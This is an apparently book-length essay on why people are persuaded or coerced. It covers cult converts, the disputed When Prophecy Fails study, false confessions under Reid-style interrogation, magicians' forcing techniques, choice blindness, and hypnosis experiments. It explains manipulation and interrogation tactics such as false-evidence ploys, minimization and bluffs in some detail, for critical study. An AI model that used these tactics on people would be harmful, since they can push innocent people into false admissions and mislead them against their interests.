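### Did expertise protect anyone?

According to Barker's *New Religious Movements*, converts to the best-known new religions in the West were disproportionately well-educated and middle-class. One Unification Church member Barker met had a good history degree from Cambridge. The movements often looked for recruits among students, so this pattern does not mean that education makes people easier to recruit, though a degree clearly did not guarantee safety.

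The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, a more extreme case, also appealed especially to young, well-educated people, Barker writes, at a time when Japan's newer religions offered mystical knowledge and control over mind and body. In March 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Masami Tsuchiya, who made sarin for the group, had studied organic chemistry at graduate level, and Ikuo Hayashi, one of the men who released it, was a heart surgeon. They knew from their training what the gas would do, but the belief on which the rest depended was that their guru, Shoko Asahara, was right about the end of the world, and their training gave them no special ability to judge that.

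Nobody has counted the chemists and doctors Aum tried and failed to recruit, so scientists may still have been harder to recruit than other people. The case does show that people can let someone else make their larger judgements and still keep their professional skills, which they then use for the group.

### The reassessment of *When Prophecy Fails*

A physician, Charles Laughead, was also at the centre of the most famous study of a small religious group. In 1954 a Chicago-area housewife, Dorothy Martin, announced that a flood would strike on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that the believers avoided publicity until the flood failed to come, then became more convinced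 and began to seek converts. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and change a belief or an action to reduce it.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) draws on Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that the book's central story is false. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. Laughead had sent out announcements that a UFO magazine printed, and Martin had told an observer that her job was now to gather recruits. After the date passed, the group broke up. By 1955 Martin was telling a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected a saucer to collect her in person.

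The researchers also helped to create the events they reported. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out and told Laughead that he was losing his faith. Laughead reassured him with a passionate speech. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin then wrote the message that the group's goodness had averted the flood. One of the paid observers also made up messages from space for another member.

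Festinger was inconsistent about how many people in the group were committed. The 1956 book counts 33 people at the meetings in Michigan, of whom only eight were heavily committed. A year later, he described a group of 25 to 30 who believed completely. Kelly also cites four later studies of groups whose predictions had failed, among them Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses. None found the burst of recruiting that the book's theory predicts.

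Kelly goes further than the evidence in places. Some of his case for lost belief rests on what Martin and the Laugheads left out of their later writings, but people can quietly hold on to a belief that embarrasses them. All three remained devoted to messages from aliens, and the Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955 on a different psychic's word. The failure seems to have ended the group and belief in that particular prediction, but not the general outlook behind them.

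Even so, the study can no longer serve as evidence that committed believers cling harder to a claim after events disprove it. Dissonance theory does not depend on this study, because a large body of laboratory work supports it. But anyone who argues that facts cannot persuade a deeply committed person needs other evidence. Mr Lee, who set out to meet his invented fiancée after an FBI agent had warned him, is one example, though he had not yet seen events disprove his belief.

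Laughead's speech is still interesting despite how Riecken obtained it. He had lost his university job over his preaching, and newspapers were mocking him. "I've cut every bridge," he said, and "I can't afford to doubt." In other words, he now had so much to lose by being wrong that he preferred not to consider the possibility.

### Whom a member can ask

The investment manager in the long cryptocurrency fraud checked his decision with a support desk that the swindlers ran, but he could still have asked a colleague or a friend at any time. Over months or years, a high-control group replaces the people a member would naturally ask, until the member's housemates, employer and spouse all belong to the group.

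Members of the Unification Church were rarely alone, yet Barker found that many had nobody they could discuss a doubt with. They regarded outsiders as satanic, and fellow members might feel obliged to report a doubter to the leaders. Some talked to Barker instead, because she lived among them without being a member. A person can therefore be isolated from outside advice, even severely, while surrounded by friends all day.

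People can also adopt a group's standards without anyone planning it. Galanti spent a summer doing fieldwork in a Guatemalan village. After a month she could not remember her husband's voice, and she turned down fine weavings at $30 as too expensive, though similar ones would have cost over $100 at home. Nobody in the village was trying to influence her, but she had begun to judge prices by the standards of the people around her, and she noticed only after she left.

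Barker reports that parents who paid deprogrammers to kidnap their adult children often saw them return to the movement more fanatical than before, though most would probably have left on their own in time. The children also stopped trusting their parents, who had been among the last outsiders they might have asked for advice.

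## Why do people confess to things they did not do?

A police interrogation usually lasts an hour or two, far less time than a long fraud or a religious group's seminar, yet some innocent people have confessed to murder by the end of one. The National Registry of Exonerations lists more than 3,600 Americans whom courts wrongly convicted. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (2025), a research review by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, reports that 13% of them had confessed, rising to 23% in homicide cases. In one way these confessions are harder to explain than losses to fraud, because an innocent suspect knows from the start that he did not commit the crime, whereas the investment manager could not see what was behind the app on his screen.

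### Three kinds of false confession

Some people confess without police pressure. After someone kidnapped Charles Lindbergh's infant son in 1932, 200 people claimed to have done it. People who make these voluntary false confessions may want fame or feel a need for punishment, but perhaps the most common motive is to protect the real culprit, often a relative or friend. Few such confessions appear in records of wrongful convictions. According to *European exonerations*, this is probably because investigators often see through them before trial, and because someone shielding a friend has little reason to clear their own name.

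In a compliant false confession, someone who knows they are innocent confesses to end the interrogation, or in the hope of getting sleep, a phone call or permission to go home. In 1989, New York police questioned five teenagers at length about an attack on a jogger in Central Park, and all five confessed. Each put the others at the centre of the story, played down his own part and expected the police to let him go. They retracted their confessions immediately, but juries convicted them, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

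In 1973 Peter Reilly, who was 18, found his mother beaten to death. During hours of questioning, police told him that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test was infallible. "This test is giving me doubts right now," he said. Later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it," and then he described a vivid memory of slashing her throat with a razor. A court convicted him, but he was soon freed and exonerated. Reilly had made an internalized false confession, in which the suspect comes to believe the accusation. His words suggest that he first inferred his guilt from the test and formed the memory afterwards.

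Such beliefs often fade once the pressure stops, but not always. Two members of the "Beatrice Six", a group wrongly convicted over a Nebraska murder, still had vivid "memories" of the crime after DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later.

Psychologists have used these three categories since 1985, and they have held up despite some criticism, according to *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*. Ruth's paying an invoice to avoid a row resembles a compliant confession, and her belief a month later that the payment was sound resembles an internalized one.

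### From accusation to admission

Many American detectives have learned the Reid technique, which John Reid developed in the 1940s and his firm still teaches. It begins with an interview in which the detective decides whether the suspect is lying, partly from signs such as slouching or looking away. These signs are poor guides, and in experiments ordinary people tell lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Training does not improve this significantly. Some detectives therefore begin an interrogation convinced that an innocent person is guilty. In one experiment, volunteers who expected guilt pressed their suspects harder. The suspects then sounded so defensive that people who heard the tapes judged them guilty, even when they were innocent.

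The interrogation takes place in a small, bare room, away from the suspect's family and friends. People under stress want company, so being alone makes the suspect more eager to leave. It also means nobody can tell the suspect whether the detective's claims are plausible.

The detective then states the suspect's guilt as fact, interrupts denials and dismisses alibis. The suspect learns that an honest answer, which would settle the question in most conversations, only leads the detective to ask again.

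Next the detective presents evidence, which in the United States may be invented. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents lying in pools of blood. After several hours of accusations and denials, a detective told him that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker. His father was still in a coma and soon died. Tankleff confessed, and was not exonerated until 18 years later. The US Supreme Court allowed such lies, called false-evidence ploys, in 1969, but police in much of the world may not use them. The ploys are powerful because they give an innocent suspect something to explain. If Tankleff trusted his father and believed the detective, the remaining explanation was that his own memory was wrong.

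Alongside the accusations, the detective may use minimization, offering sympathy and a story in which the act was an accident, the victim's fault, or something anyone might have done. A detective told Brendan Dassey, a teenager whose conviction in Wisconsin is still in dispute, "It's not your fault." Shortly after agreeing to confess to murder, Dassey asked whether he would get back to school in time for a project. Whether or not he was guilty, he had clearly misjudged the consequences of confessing.

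Finally, the detective offers the suspect a choice between two admissions, such as "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?" Someone exhausted by hours of accusation may compare the two options and forget that both are false. The milder answer is still an admission, and the detective then works to turn it into a full account of the crime. This process is another example of graded commitment, but it takes a single night or less.

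### What experiments have found

Researchers cannot accuse volunteers of a serious crime, so in 1996 Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer. The experimenter warned the students not to touch the ALT key, then had them type characters as another person read them out. The computer was set up to crash, and when it did, the experimenter accused the student of hitting the key and asked for a signed confession. Nobody had hit it, but 48% signed. When the person reading aloud, who was secretly working for the experimenters, claimed to have seen the student hit the key, 94% signed. The false witness also raised the share who privately said they had done it from 12% to 55%.

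Typing speed also mattered. Among students who typed slowly and faced no false witness, 35% signed, whereas every student who typed fast and faced a false witness signed. People can hit a key without noticing, particularly when they are in a hurry, so many of these students had good reason to doubt themselves. Someone falsely accused of murder would have less reason, because a murder is much harder to commit unknowingly.

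Later studies varied the crime and the tactics, and Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, combined 29 of them. They report results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. If *p*₁ is the share of innocent people who confess after a tactic, and *p*₀ is the share who confess when someone simply asks them, then:

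odds ratio = [*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ ÷ (1 − *p*₀)]

An odds ratio of 1 means the tactic makes no difference. For false evidence, the ratio was 2.98. Suppose 20 out of 100 innocent people would confess when asked directly, which gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.98 gives odds of about 0.75, which means about 43 out of 100 would confess. In this example, the number of people confessing slightly more than doubles when the odds triple.

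Kassin and colleagues cite a 2023 version of this meta-analysis, with odds ratios of 2.88 for false evidence and 2.61 for minimization. In the published version, the effect of minimization compared with direct questioning was not statistically significant. The effect of false evidence was significant, but its odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.59 to 5.59. Catlin and colleagues also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and some of their direct and indirect comparisons disagreed. The most famous result in this field, the jump from 48% to 94% in the 1996 experiment, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 17, which is much larger than is typical.

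Minimization seems to work partly by implying leniency, even when the interrogator promises nothing and offers only moral excuses for the act. When people read an interrogation transcript in which the detective blamed the victim, they expected a lighter sentence for the suspect, much as readers did when the detective openly offered leniency. In another experiment, researchers accused students of cheating. Minimizing remarks increased confessions from the guilty but increased false confessions even more.

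A subtler tactic is the bluff, in which a detective mentions evidence that might exist, such as a sample awaiting a laboratory test, without claiming that it implicates the suspect. Bluffs can lead innocent people to confess, though one would expect them to worry only the guilty. Kassin and a colleague repeated the computer experiment and told some students that a server had recorded their keystrokes, but that nobody could check the record yet. Of these students, 87% signed a confession, compared with 27% of those who heard no such claim. In a second experiment the figures were 74% and 47%, and no student came to believe the accusation.

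Innocent people probably sign because they expect the recording to clear them, so signing seems to carry little risk. Jeffrey Deskovic confessed to a rape and murder after police told him that they had DNA to test. "I thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end," he later explained. The DNA did not match his, but a jury convicted him, and he spent 16 years in prison.

The bluff experiments had only 13 to 19 people in each group, and an experiment on cheating that used unseen camera footage as the bluff found no effect. John E. Reid and Associates objects in its *Research Review* that no authority on interrogation it knows of recommends the situation the experimenters created. In the first bluff experiment, 36% of students still signed when the witness said their hands had been nowhere near the key. The truthful witness did not obviously help, though with so few people the experiment could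 have missed a real benefit.

### Long nights

American police estimate that their interrogations last 1.6 hours on average. In 47 proven false confessions for which researchers had times, the average was 16.3 hours. Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski point out in *False Confessions* (2024) that the second figure includes time in custody between rounds of questioning, when some suspects sleep. They are right that the two numbers are not comparable, but long custody still keeps a suspect away from home, and often from a proper night's sleep.

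In one experiment, researchers kept some participants awake all night, let others sleep, and in the morning asked everyone to sign a false statement that they had pressed a forbidden key. Those who had stayed awake were more likely to sign. Kassin and colleagues report that the odds of signing were 4.5 times higher among participants who said they felt very sleepy. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* describes a prominent theory that resisting pressure uses up a limited supply of self-control. The sleep experiment fits this theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that tired people think less about consequences.

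Welner and colleagues reply that the threat of a murder charge would keep a suspect alert. But Danial Williams, a US Navy sailor, falsely confessed despite that threat when police in Norfolk, Virginia, questioned him for 11 hours about the rape and murder of a neighbour. During the night they lied to him about a lie-detector test and other evidence, according to *Interrogation and Confessions*. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* reports that he confessed between five and six in the morning. A single case cannot separate the effect of tiredness from that of the lies.

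### Why innocent people talk without a lawyer

American police must tell suspects in custody that they may stay silent and have a lawyer present. At least about 80% give up these rights. In an experiment with a mock theft, 81% of innocent participants signed them away, compared with 36% of guilty ones. The gap remained even when the interrogator seemed hostile and had plainly made up his mind.

Most of the innocent participants explained that they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. People tend to overestimate how well others can read their thoughts and feelings, and many believe the world is basically fair. Guilty participants knew what a lawyer would protect them from. Innocent people also show weaker physical signs of stress than guilty people when first accused.

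The innocent suspects were overconfident in a different way from investors who are sure they can spot a fraud. They were right about the facts but wrongly assumed that this would protect them, so they turned down a lawyer, the only outsider who could have joined them in the room.

### Trained people

In *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013) studied 861 active-duty personnel at the US Navy's Survival School, which prepares sailors for interrogation. After four days of classroom teaching, the trainees spent four days evading capture and then up to 72 hours in a mock prisoner-of-war camp. Each faced a 30-minute interrogation alone with an instructor, who could slap or punch them. They had to look him in the face throughout.

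About an hour later, a researcher went into the isolation cells of 85 trainees and handed each a photograph of a man who was not their interrogator. While they looked at it, the researcher asked whether their interrogator had given them food or a blanket or let them speak to other prisoners. The questions never stated that the man in the picture was the interrogator. After their release, the trainees tried to identify their interrogator from nine photographs. None of the photographs showed him, and the trainees could answer "not present". Of the 85, 65 picked the man whose photograph they had seen in the cell. In a comparison group of 158 who had not seen his picture beforehand, 13 picked him.

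Other trainees received a questionnaire that contained false assumptions. The interrogation room had no telephone, but 98% of those told to describe its telephone reported one, compared with 10% of those who received a neutral question. When asked about an interrogator's weapon in a similar way, 27% reported one, compared with 3% of those asked neutrally. The researchers also added weapons to a video of a propaganda lecture and showed it to a third group, who had all attended the lecture. About half later reported weapons when the video showed instructors they knew, compared with 11% when it showed strangers.

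The study measured memory errors, and nobody in it confessed to anything. Morgan and colleagues could not tell whether the trainees remembered the false details or just accepted them. They also had no civilians for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. But it did not make the trainees immune, even to misinformation about a man they had stared at for half an hour. The school teaches them to resist open pressure from an enemy, whereas the misleading photograph came with a few mild questions.

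A more famous and much more disputed case concerns Paul Ingram, a sheriff's deputy in Olympia, Washington, whose two adult daughters accused him of sexual abuse in 1988. He had 16 years' experience and had read suspects their rights hundreds of times, but he gave up his own right to a lawyer. Over the following months, detectives questioned him repeatedly while he was in solitary confinement, and his minister visited him. A psychologist working for the prosecution led him through a relaxation exercise. His confessions grew, and he pleaded guilty to six counts of rape in May 1989.

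Richard Ofshe, the sociologist who later wrote with Margaret Singer about "highly deployable" group members, advised the prosecution. He suspected that Ingram was imagining crimes that others had suggested to him. On his first day, he made up an accusation of another sexual crime involving two of Ingram's children and presented it to Ingram. Ingram said he did not remember it, and Ofshe told him to try recalling it in his usual way. The next day, Ingram produced a three-page confession, which he would not withdraw even after Ofshe spent hours telling him the event never happened. Ofshe concluded that Ingram had formed false memories in a trance, and psychology textbooks repeated the story.

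Olio and Cornell, in *The Facade of Scientific Documentation*, checked the court records and found serious problems with the test. The invented crime resembled allegations already in the case, and one daughter later told detectives a similar story. Ingram had also confessed to abusing his daughters on the first day of questioning, before the relaxation exercise and before he had seen his minister. The sheriff said Ingram had basically confessed within five minutes. Nobody had measured how suggestible he was or shown that he had ever been in a trance. The judge who refused to let him withdraw his plea said a proper test would have used something completely unlike anything that could have happened.

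Olio and Cornell do not try to settle whether Ingram was guilty. On the first day he said "I really believe that the allegations did occur", which is an odd way to describe one's own actions and resembles Reilly's reasoning from the polygraph. But a guilty man avoiding details might talk like that too. Several courts and a clemency board rejected Ingram's later claims of innocence. The case is therefore poor evidence that a trained officer can come to believe he committed crimes he did not. It does show that an officer who knew interrogation procedure thoroughly still did not ask for a lawyer.

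### Can a crashed computer stand in for a murder charge?

Welner and colleagues argue that experiments with students reveal little about real interrogations. A student who signs a statement about a computer key loses almost nothing, whereas a murder suspect may lose decades of freedom and so has much more reason to resist. Of the 29 studies in the meta-analysis, 23 used students, and none used real suspects. The Reid firm, which sells interrogation training and so has an interest in this argument, hosts the paper on its website. On the other side, Kassin ran several of the experiments that his review relies on.

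The objection applies especially to research on false memories of crime. Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported in 2015 that they had led participants to recall committing crimes, including violent ones, that never took place. They acknowledged that "there were probably no perceived negative consequences of confessing" in their study. Other researchers have disputed how many participants formed false memories. The count depends on what qualifies as a false memory. Someone who says "I suppose I must have hit her, probably with a stone" might be remembering, believing the interviewer without remembering anything, or guessing to be helpful. Reilly seems to have passed through something like all three, and a researcher would have classified him differently at different hours.

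Laboratory results also depend heavily on the accusation. In one study in the meta-analysis, police officers questioned 120 men who had refused to cheat on a task, and none falsely confessed. People are more certain about whether they cheated than about whether a finger slipped. The experiments are therefore most informative about people who have reason to doubt their memory or judgement.

The main reply to the objection is exoneration records, which include people who falsely confessed when the stakes were real. In Europe, 37% of 136 recorded exonerations involved false confessions. In both Europe and the United States, the proportion is higher for homicide than for crimes overall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that severe penalties keep innocent people from confessing. However, police may press suspects harder in murder cases, and lawyers may work harder to overturn the convictions.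 Welner and colleagues themselves accept that lies about failed polygraph tests have led innocent people to confess to serious crimes.

Welner and colleagues have a better case against the way researchers use these records. Some collections include people who pleaded guilty on a lawyer's advice, or whose innocence prosecutors still dispute. The records also contain no suspects who faced the same tactics and held out, so researchers cannot use them to measure how much any one tactic contributed. Welner and colleagues prefer a survey of 249 prisoners in which the length of an interrogation made no difference to whether they confessed. But that survey did not separate true confessions from false ones, and a quarter of the prisoners had intended to confess before the questioning began.

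Nobody knows how often people falsely confess. A 1998 estimate put wrongful convictions due to false confessions at a few in every 100,000 convictions, but Ofshe and a colleague replied that no one kept the statistics needed to calculate it. When researchers asked Scottish prisoners, a third said they had falsely confessed to police at least once. Of those, more than 62% said their main reason was to cover for someone else, and only 4% said it was to end their contact with the police. Most of these prisoners were serving sentences for non-violent offences, and nobody could check their stories. Recordings of complete interrogations, which many American states now require, may eventually show how often suspects resist pressure to confess.

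## What do magic and hypnosis show about choices that feel free?

Magicians entertain people with choices in which either answer suits the person asking, as when a detective offers a suspect two admissions to choose between. They call any method of steering a spectator to a particular card or object a "force", and it works only if the spectator feels that the choice was free. Psychologists have tested several forces on passers-by and students, and their counts include the people who did not pick the intended card.

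### Forces that fix the outcome

In a force called Equivoque, or the magician's choice, the spectator's decisions have no effect on the result. Suppose four cards lie face down in a row and the magician wants the spectator to end up with the third. The magician asks the spectator to touch two cards. If the third card is one of them, the magician removes the other two; otherwise, the magician removes the two that were touched. The spectator then touches one of the remaining pair, and the magician removes whichever card isn't the third. The trick depends on the word "touch", which, unlike "choose", leaves open whether the card will be kept or removed.

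In *The Magician's Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn tried this trick on 101 people in a university café. On average, participants rated their freedom to touch the cards they wanted at 80 out of 100, and their influence over the final card at 53. None of them said they had understood the trick. The experimenter then performed it three times in a row for each of 50 other people. Their sense of influence did not fall significantly, though they felt somewhat less free each time. By contrast, tricks that rely on drawing attention away are far less effective on a second viewing.

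In about half the runs, the experimenter kept what people touched in one round and discarded it in the other, and people let the inconsistency pass. Pailhès and colleagues compare this to the "Moses illusion". When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

The ratings alone overstate the trick's effect. In a third experiment, participants touched slips of paper naming holiday destinations, and the experimenter told one group at the start that they would get Paris. That group still rated their freedom at 76 and their influence at 44, compared with 87 and 62 for people who went through the Equivoque. Everyone really was free to touch any slip, so a high freedom score doesn't show that the trick fooled anyone. The difference between the groups better measures the trick's effect, and it is modest. The trick also did not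 make people like Paris significantly more.

### Forces that change the odds

Other forces influence the decision itself, so they can fail. In *Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015), a professional magician asked people on the streets and campuses of Vancouver to choose a card by looking at the deck as he flipped through it. He did this in about half a second and let one card show for longer than the others. Of the 105 people analysed, 103 (98%) chose that card, and 91% of those 103 said they had felt free. When the magician asked 61 of them why they had chosen it, about half had no reason. Ten gave explanations that could not have been right, mostly that the card had a bright colour, and some said this about a black card.

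In the test that produced the 98% figure, the card was probably the only one that anyone could see clearly, so most people had nothing else to choose. The magician also asked people in person whether he had influenced them, and several said later that they had felt nervous or under pressure. Olson and colleagues then repeated the test on a computer, with no magician. Each of 43 students watched 28 rapid sequences of 26 cards, in which one card stayed on the screen about three times as long as the rest. They chose that card 30% of the time, compared with about 4% expected by chance. *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose* (Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues, 2013) reports a figure of 45% for a live performance by another magician. The same basic method can therefore steer from about a third of choices to nearly all of them.

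An even simpler force relies on the position of the cards. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, laid four cards face down and asked 100 people to push one forward. The third card from the left is the easiest for a right-handed person to reach, and 55% pushed it, against 25% expected by chance. Over two experiments the figure was 52%. People who chose this card felt as free as those who chose another, and they underestimated how many others would choose it.

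The force was weaker when the experimenter asked people to "choose a card" and then push it. Reminding them that they were making a decision seems to have made them choose more deliberately. The first experiment only just detected this difference among the right-handed participants, but the second confirmed it.

Hints in speech and gesture have less effect. In a routine associated with the British mentalist Derren Brown, the performer asks someone to imagine a card while giving cues such as sketching the number three in the air. Pailhès and Kuhn tested the routine in *Influencing choices with conversational primes*. Most people chose a different card, but 17.8% chose the three of diamonds, according to Medical Xpress' *Psychologists show that embedding primes in a person's speech can influence people's decision making* (2020). That is about nine times the one in 52 expected by chance, though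 the comparison is rough because people favour some cards over others when asked to name one. A third chose a diamond, compared with the quarter expected by chance.

*A framework for using magic to study the mind* draws a similar contrast between forcing, which can have large effects, and subliminal cues, whose effects are reliable but small. The strongest forcing techniques control what the spectator can see or what happens after the spectator answers. Hints are meant to plant a thought without changing either. An influencer who writes the list of options, or decides what each answer leads to, therefore has little need for subtle suggestion.

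### Defending a choice one did not make

A force steers people to a result, whereas in experiments on "choice blindness" people choose for themselves and the experimenter then secretly swaps what they chose. In the first of these, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants defended their choice by mentioning features found only in the face they had rejected.

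Many psychologists concluded that people have little access to their own reasons. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that some participants notice the swap but don't mention it. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed the wrong picture in eight of 30 trials. Participants objected to 56% of these swaps as they happened. When the researchers later told them about the swaps, participants identified 84% of them, and 83% of those they had not mentioned. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention, as pupils do in surprise.

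Ten of the 41 participants never objected. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them. Other participants assumed at first that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault, and spoke up only when a wrong picture appeared again.

This resembles compliance more than belief, since these people knew what they had chosen and went along with the mistake. But a second experiment, which showed 23 people black-and-white faces, gave a less clear result. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned, so they had probably missed or forgotten many of the others. Neither experiment used sleight of hand. People have more reason to doubt their own memory when someone has just handed them a photograph than when they are looking at a screen. Genuine choice blindness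 probably exists, but it is less common than the 87% suggests.

Whether people notice that their answers have been changed may also depend on how much they care about the subject. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which participants noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. The evidence conflicts, however, as the title of the study of adolescents and children shows.

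For a gatekeeper, the more useful finding may be that people can notice a change and say nothing. Suppose Ruth approves one payment and the file later shows another. She may well see the difference, decide she must have clicked the wrong line, and not mention it. A colleague who asked her about it would have a good chance of uncovering the problem.

### Does knowing about the trick help?

All participants in the Equivoque experiments had signed a form saying the study involved magic tricks, but knowing this did not help them work out the method. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Simons tested the effect of more specific knowledge, making use of the fact that one of his own experiments was already well known.

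In the original film, people in white and people in black pass basketballs, and viewers count the passes among those in white. About half of viewers fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit who walks in, thumps its chest and leaves after nearly nine seconds on screen. In the sequel, a gorilla appears again, a curtain changes colour and one of the players walks off. Simons showed the sequel to 64 people, according to Time. All 23 who knew about the first film saw the gorilla, compared with 18 of the 41 who did not.

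However, knowing about the gorilla did not help people notice the other changes. The University of Illinois' *Expecting the unexpected does not improve one's chances of seeing it* reports that 17% of viewers who knew the first film (about four people) noticed at least one of them, compared with 29% of those who did not (about 12 people). The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that knowledge made viewers worse at noticing them. When Simons presented the film at an illusion contest, most of the vision scientists in the audience knew about the gorilla and still missed one or both of the other changes.

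Warnings about particular scams may have the same limit, because people may stop looking once they have found what they were warned about.

Expertise has similar limits. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth, and 20 of the 24 missed it. More than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 untrained people who did the same task missed it too, although the radiologists were much better at finding the growths.

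Radiologists also miss things that matter medically. In another study, 50 radiologists looked for lung growths in a series of scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass, which 66% of them did not report. Years of experience made no difference. Telling doctors exactly what to look for can help a great deal. Neuroradiologists doing routine readings of brain scans missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two others, who had been told to look for that type of lesion, found at least one in about 55 of the 60 patients on average.

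Experience does sometimes help people notice unexpected objects. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. But officers, unlike the radiologists in the gorilla study, have good reason to look for the object in question. Hults and colleagues also warn that many of the medical studies were small, and that some participants may have half expected the object. No one in any of these studies was trying to deceive the viewers in person.

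### Project Alpha

One hoax tested experts who had been warned about trickery. In 1979 Washington University in St Louis received $500,000 for a psychical research laboratory led by the physicist Peter Phillips. James Randi, a magician known for exposing fake psychics, sent Phillips a list of precautions against trickery and offered to help. Two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, then presented themselves to the laboratory as psychics. They were working with Randi, who had told them to admit the deception if anyone asked them directly.

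Over many sessions, they convinced staff members that they might be able to bend metal with their minds. According to Randi's own account, published in *Skeptical Inquirer* in 1983, the researchers let the young men handle several objects at once and relaxed the conditions when they complained. For example, spoons had paper tags tied on with string, which let the pair swap the tags to make a spoon seem to have changed shape. After other researchers criticised the work in 1981, the laboratory tightened its procedures, and the apparent powers largely disappeared. Randi announced the hoax in 1983.

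Unlike most fraud victims, Phillips had received a specific written warning. But knowing physics does little to help someone spot sleight of hand, and the listed precautions could work only if people enforced them. The researchers may also have had a social reason to give way, since a psychic who felt distrusted might leave, and the laboratory had nothing to study without psychics.

Still, this is one case, and Randi both planned the hoax and wrote its best-known history. Nobody has counted the fake psychics whom other laboratories caught quickly. Shaw later became the mentalist Banachek, and Pailhès and colleagues cite his handbooks on forcing.

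### Hypnosis and trust in the setting

Some early experiments seemed to show that hypnosis could make people do dangerous things. Martin Orne and Frederick Evans repeated this work in *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment* (1965), but added people who were not hypnotised, including some who pretended to be and others who were ordinary volunteers. The experimenters told participants to pick up a dangerous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare fingers, and throw acid in an assistant's face. Hidden precautions kept everyone safe.

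Most of the hypnotised participants obeyed, but so did people who were only pretending to be hypnotised, and some of the ordinary volunteers. The situation could therefore produce obedience by itself, but without these comparison groups a reader would have attributed it to hypnosis. The experiment can't rule out an added effect of hypnosis, because the groups were very small and nearly everyone obeyed, which left little room for a difference to show.

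Participants explained afterwards that they had felt sure, correctly, that the experimenters would not let anyone come to harm. In a university laboratory, someone else has usually thought about safety, and it's often sensible to rely on that. But people may carry the same trust into a setting where nobody has taken precautions, or where the influencer has only made it look as if somebody had. Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, from the same period, raise a similar question about what participants really believed.

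This kind of trust may also help explain why most of the professionals in Anthropic's test approved a dangerous command. Some may have assumed that the company would not let them destroy anything important, and may also assume at work that another safeguard will catch their mistakes.

### What a show leaves out

Stage hypnotists usually begin by giving the whole audience a few simple suggestions, then invite the people who respond most strongly to come on stage. The performers have therefore been selected for their responsiveness, have volunteered, and face a crowd that wants them to perform. Viewers can't easily tell whether someone clucking like a chicken is deeply hypnotised, enjoying the attention, or too embarrassed to stop.

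Magicians also hide their failures. Pailhès and colleagues note that magicians need a backup plan when they use a force that can fail. If the spectator names the wrong card, the magician switches to a different trick, and the audience never learns that the first one failed. Olson, who was the magician in his own experiment, reported how many people he approached and which trials he left out, something a stage performer has no reason to do.

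A television programme may show a real effect, but editing can hide how often it fails. According to *Magic on the Menu*, the BBC series *Horizon* filmed a supermarket version of choice blindness, in which shoppers tasted jam from double-ended jars that the experimenters had secretly turned over. Viewers need the published experiments to learn how often such a swap succeeds. Suppose a producer films a mentalist trying the three of diamonds routine on 50 people. At the rate that Pailhès and Kuhn found, about nine would name the right card, and the programme could show only those nine.

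## What happens when the target is a professional gatekeeper?

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on nurses working in real hospital wards, where guarding drugs was part of their job. Unlike a stage hypnotist's performers, the nurses had not volunteered and did not know anyone was testing them.

### Two experiments with nurses

A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses who did not know him. He asked each nurse to check whether her ward had a drug called Astroten. The researchers had invented the drug and left a box of harmless pills with that name in the medicine cabinet. The label gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. The caller told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams straight away and promised to sign the order when he reached the ward.

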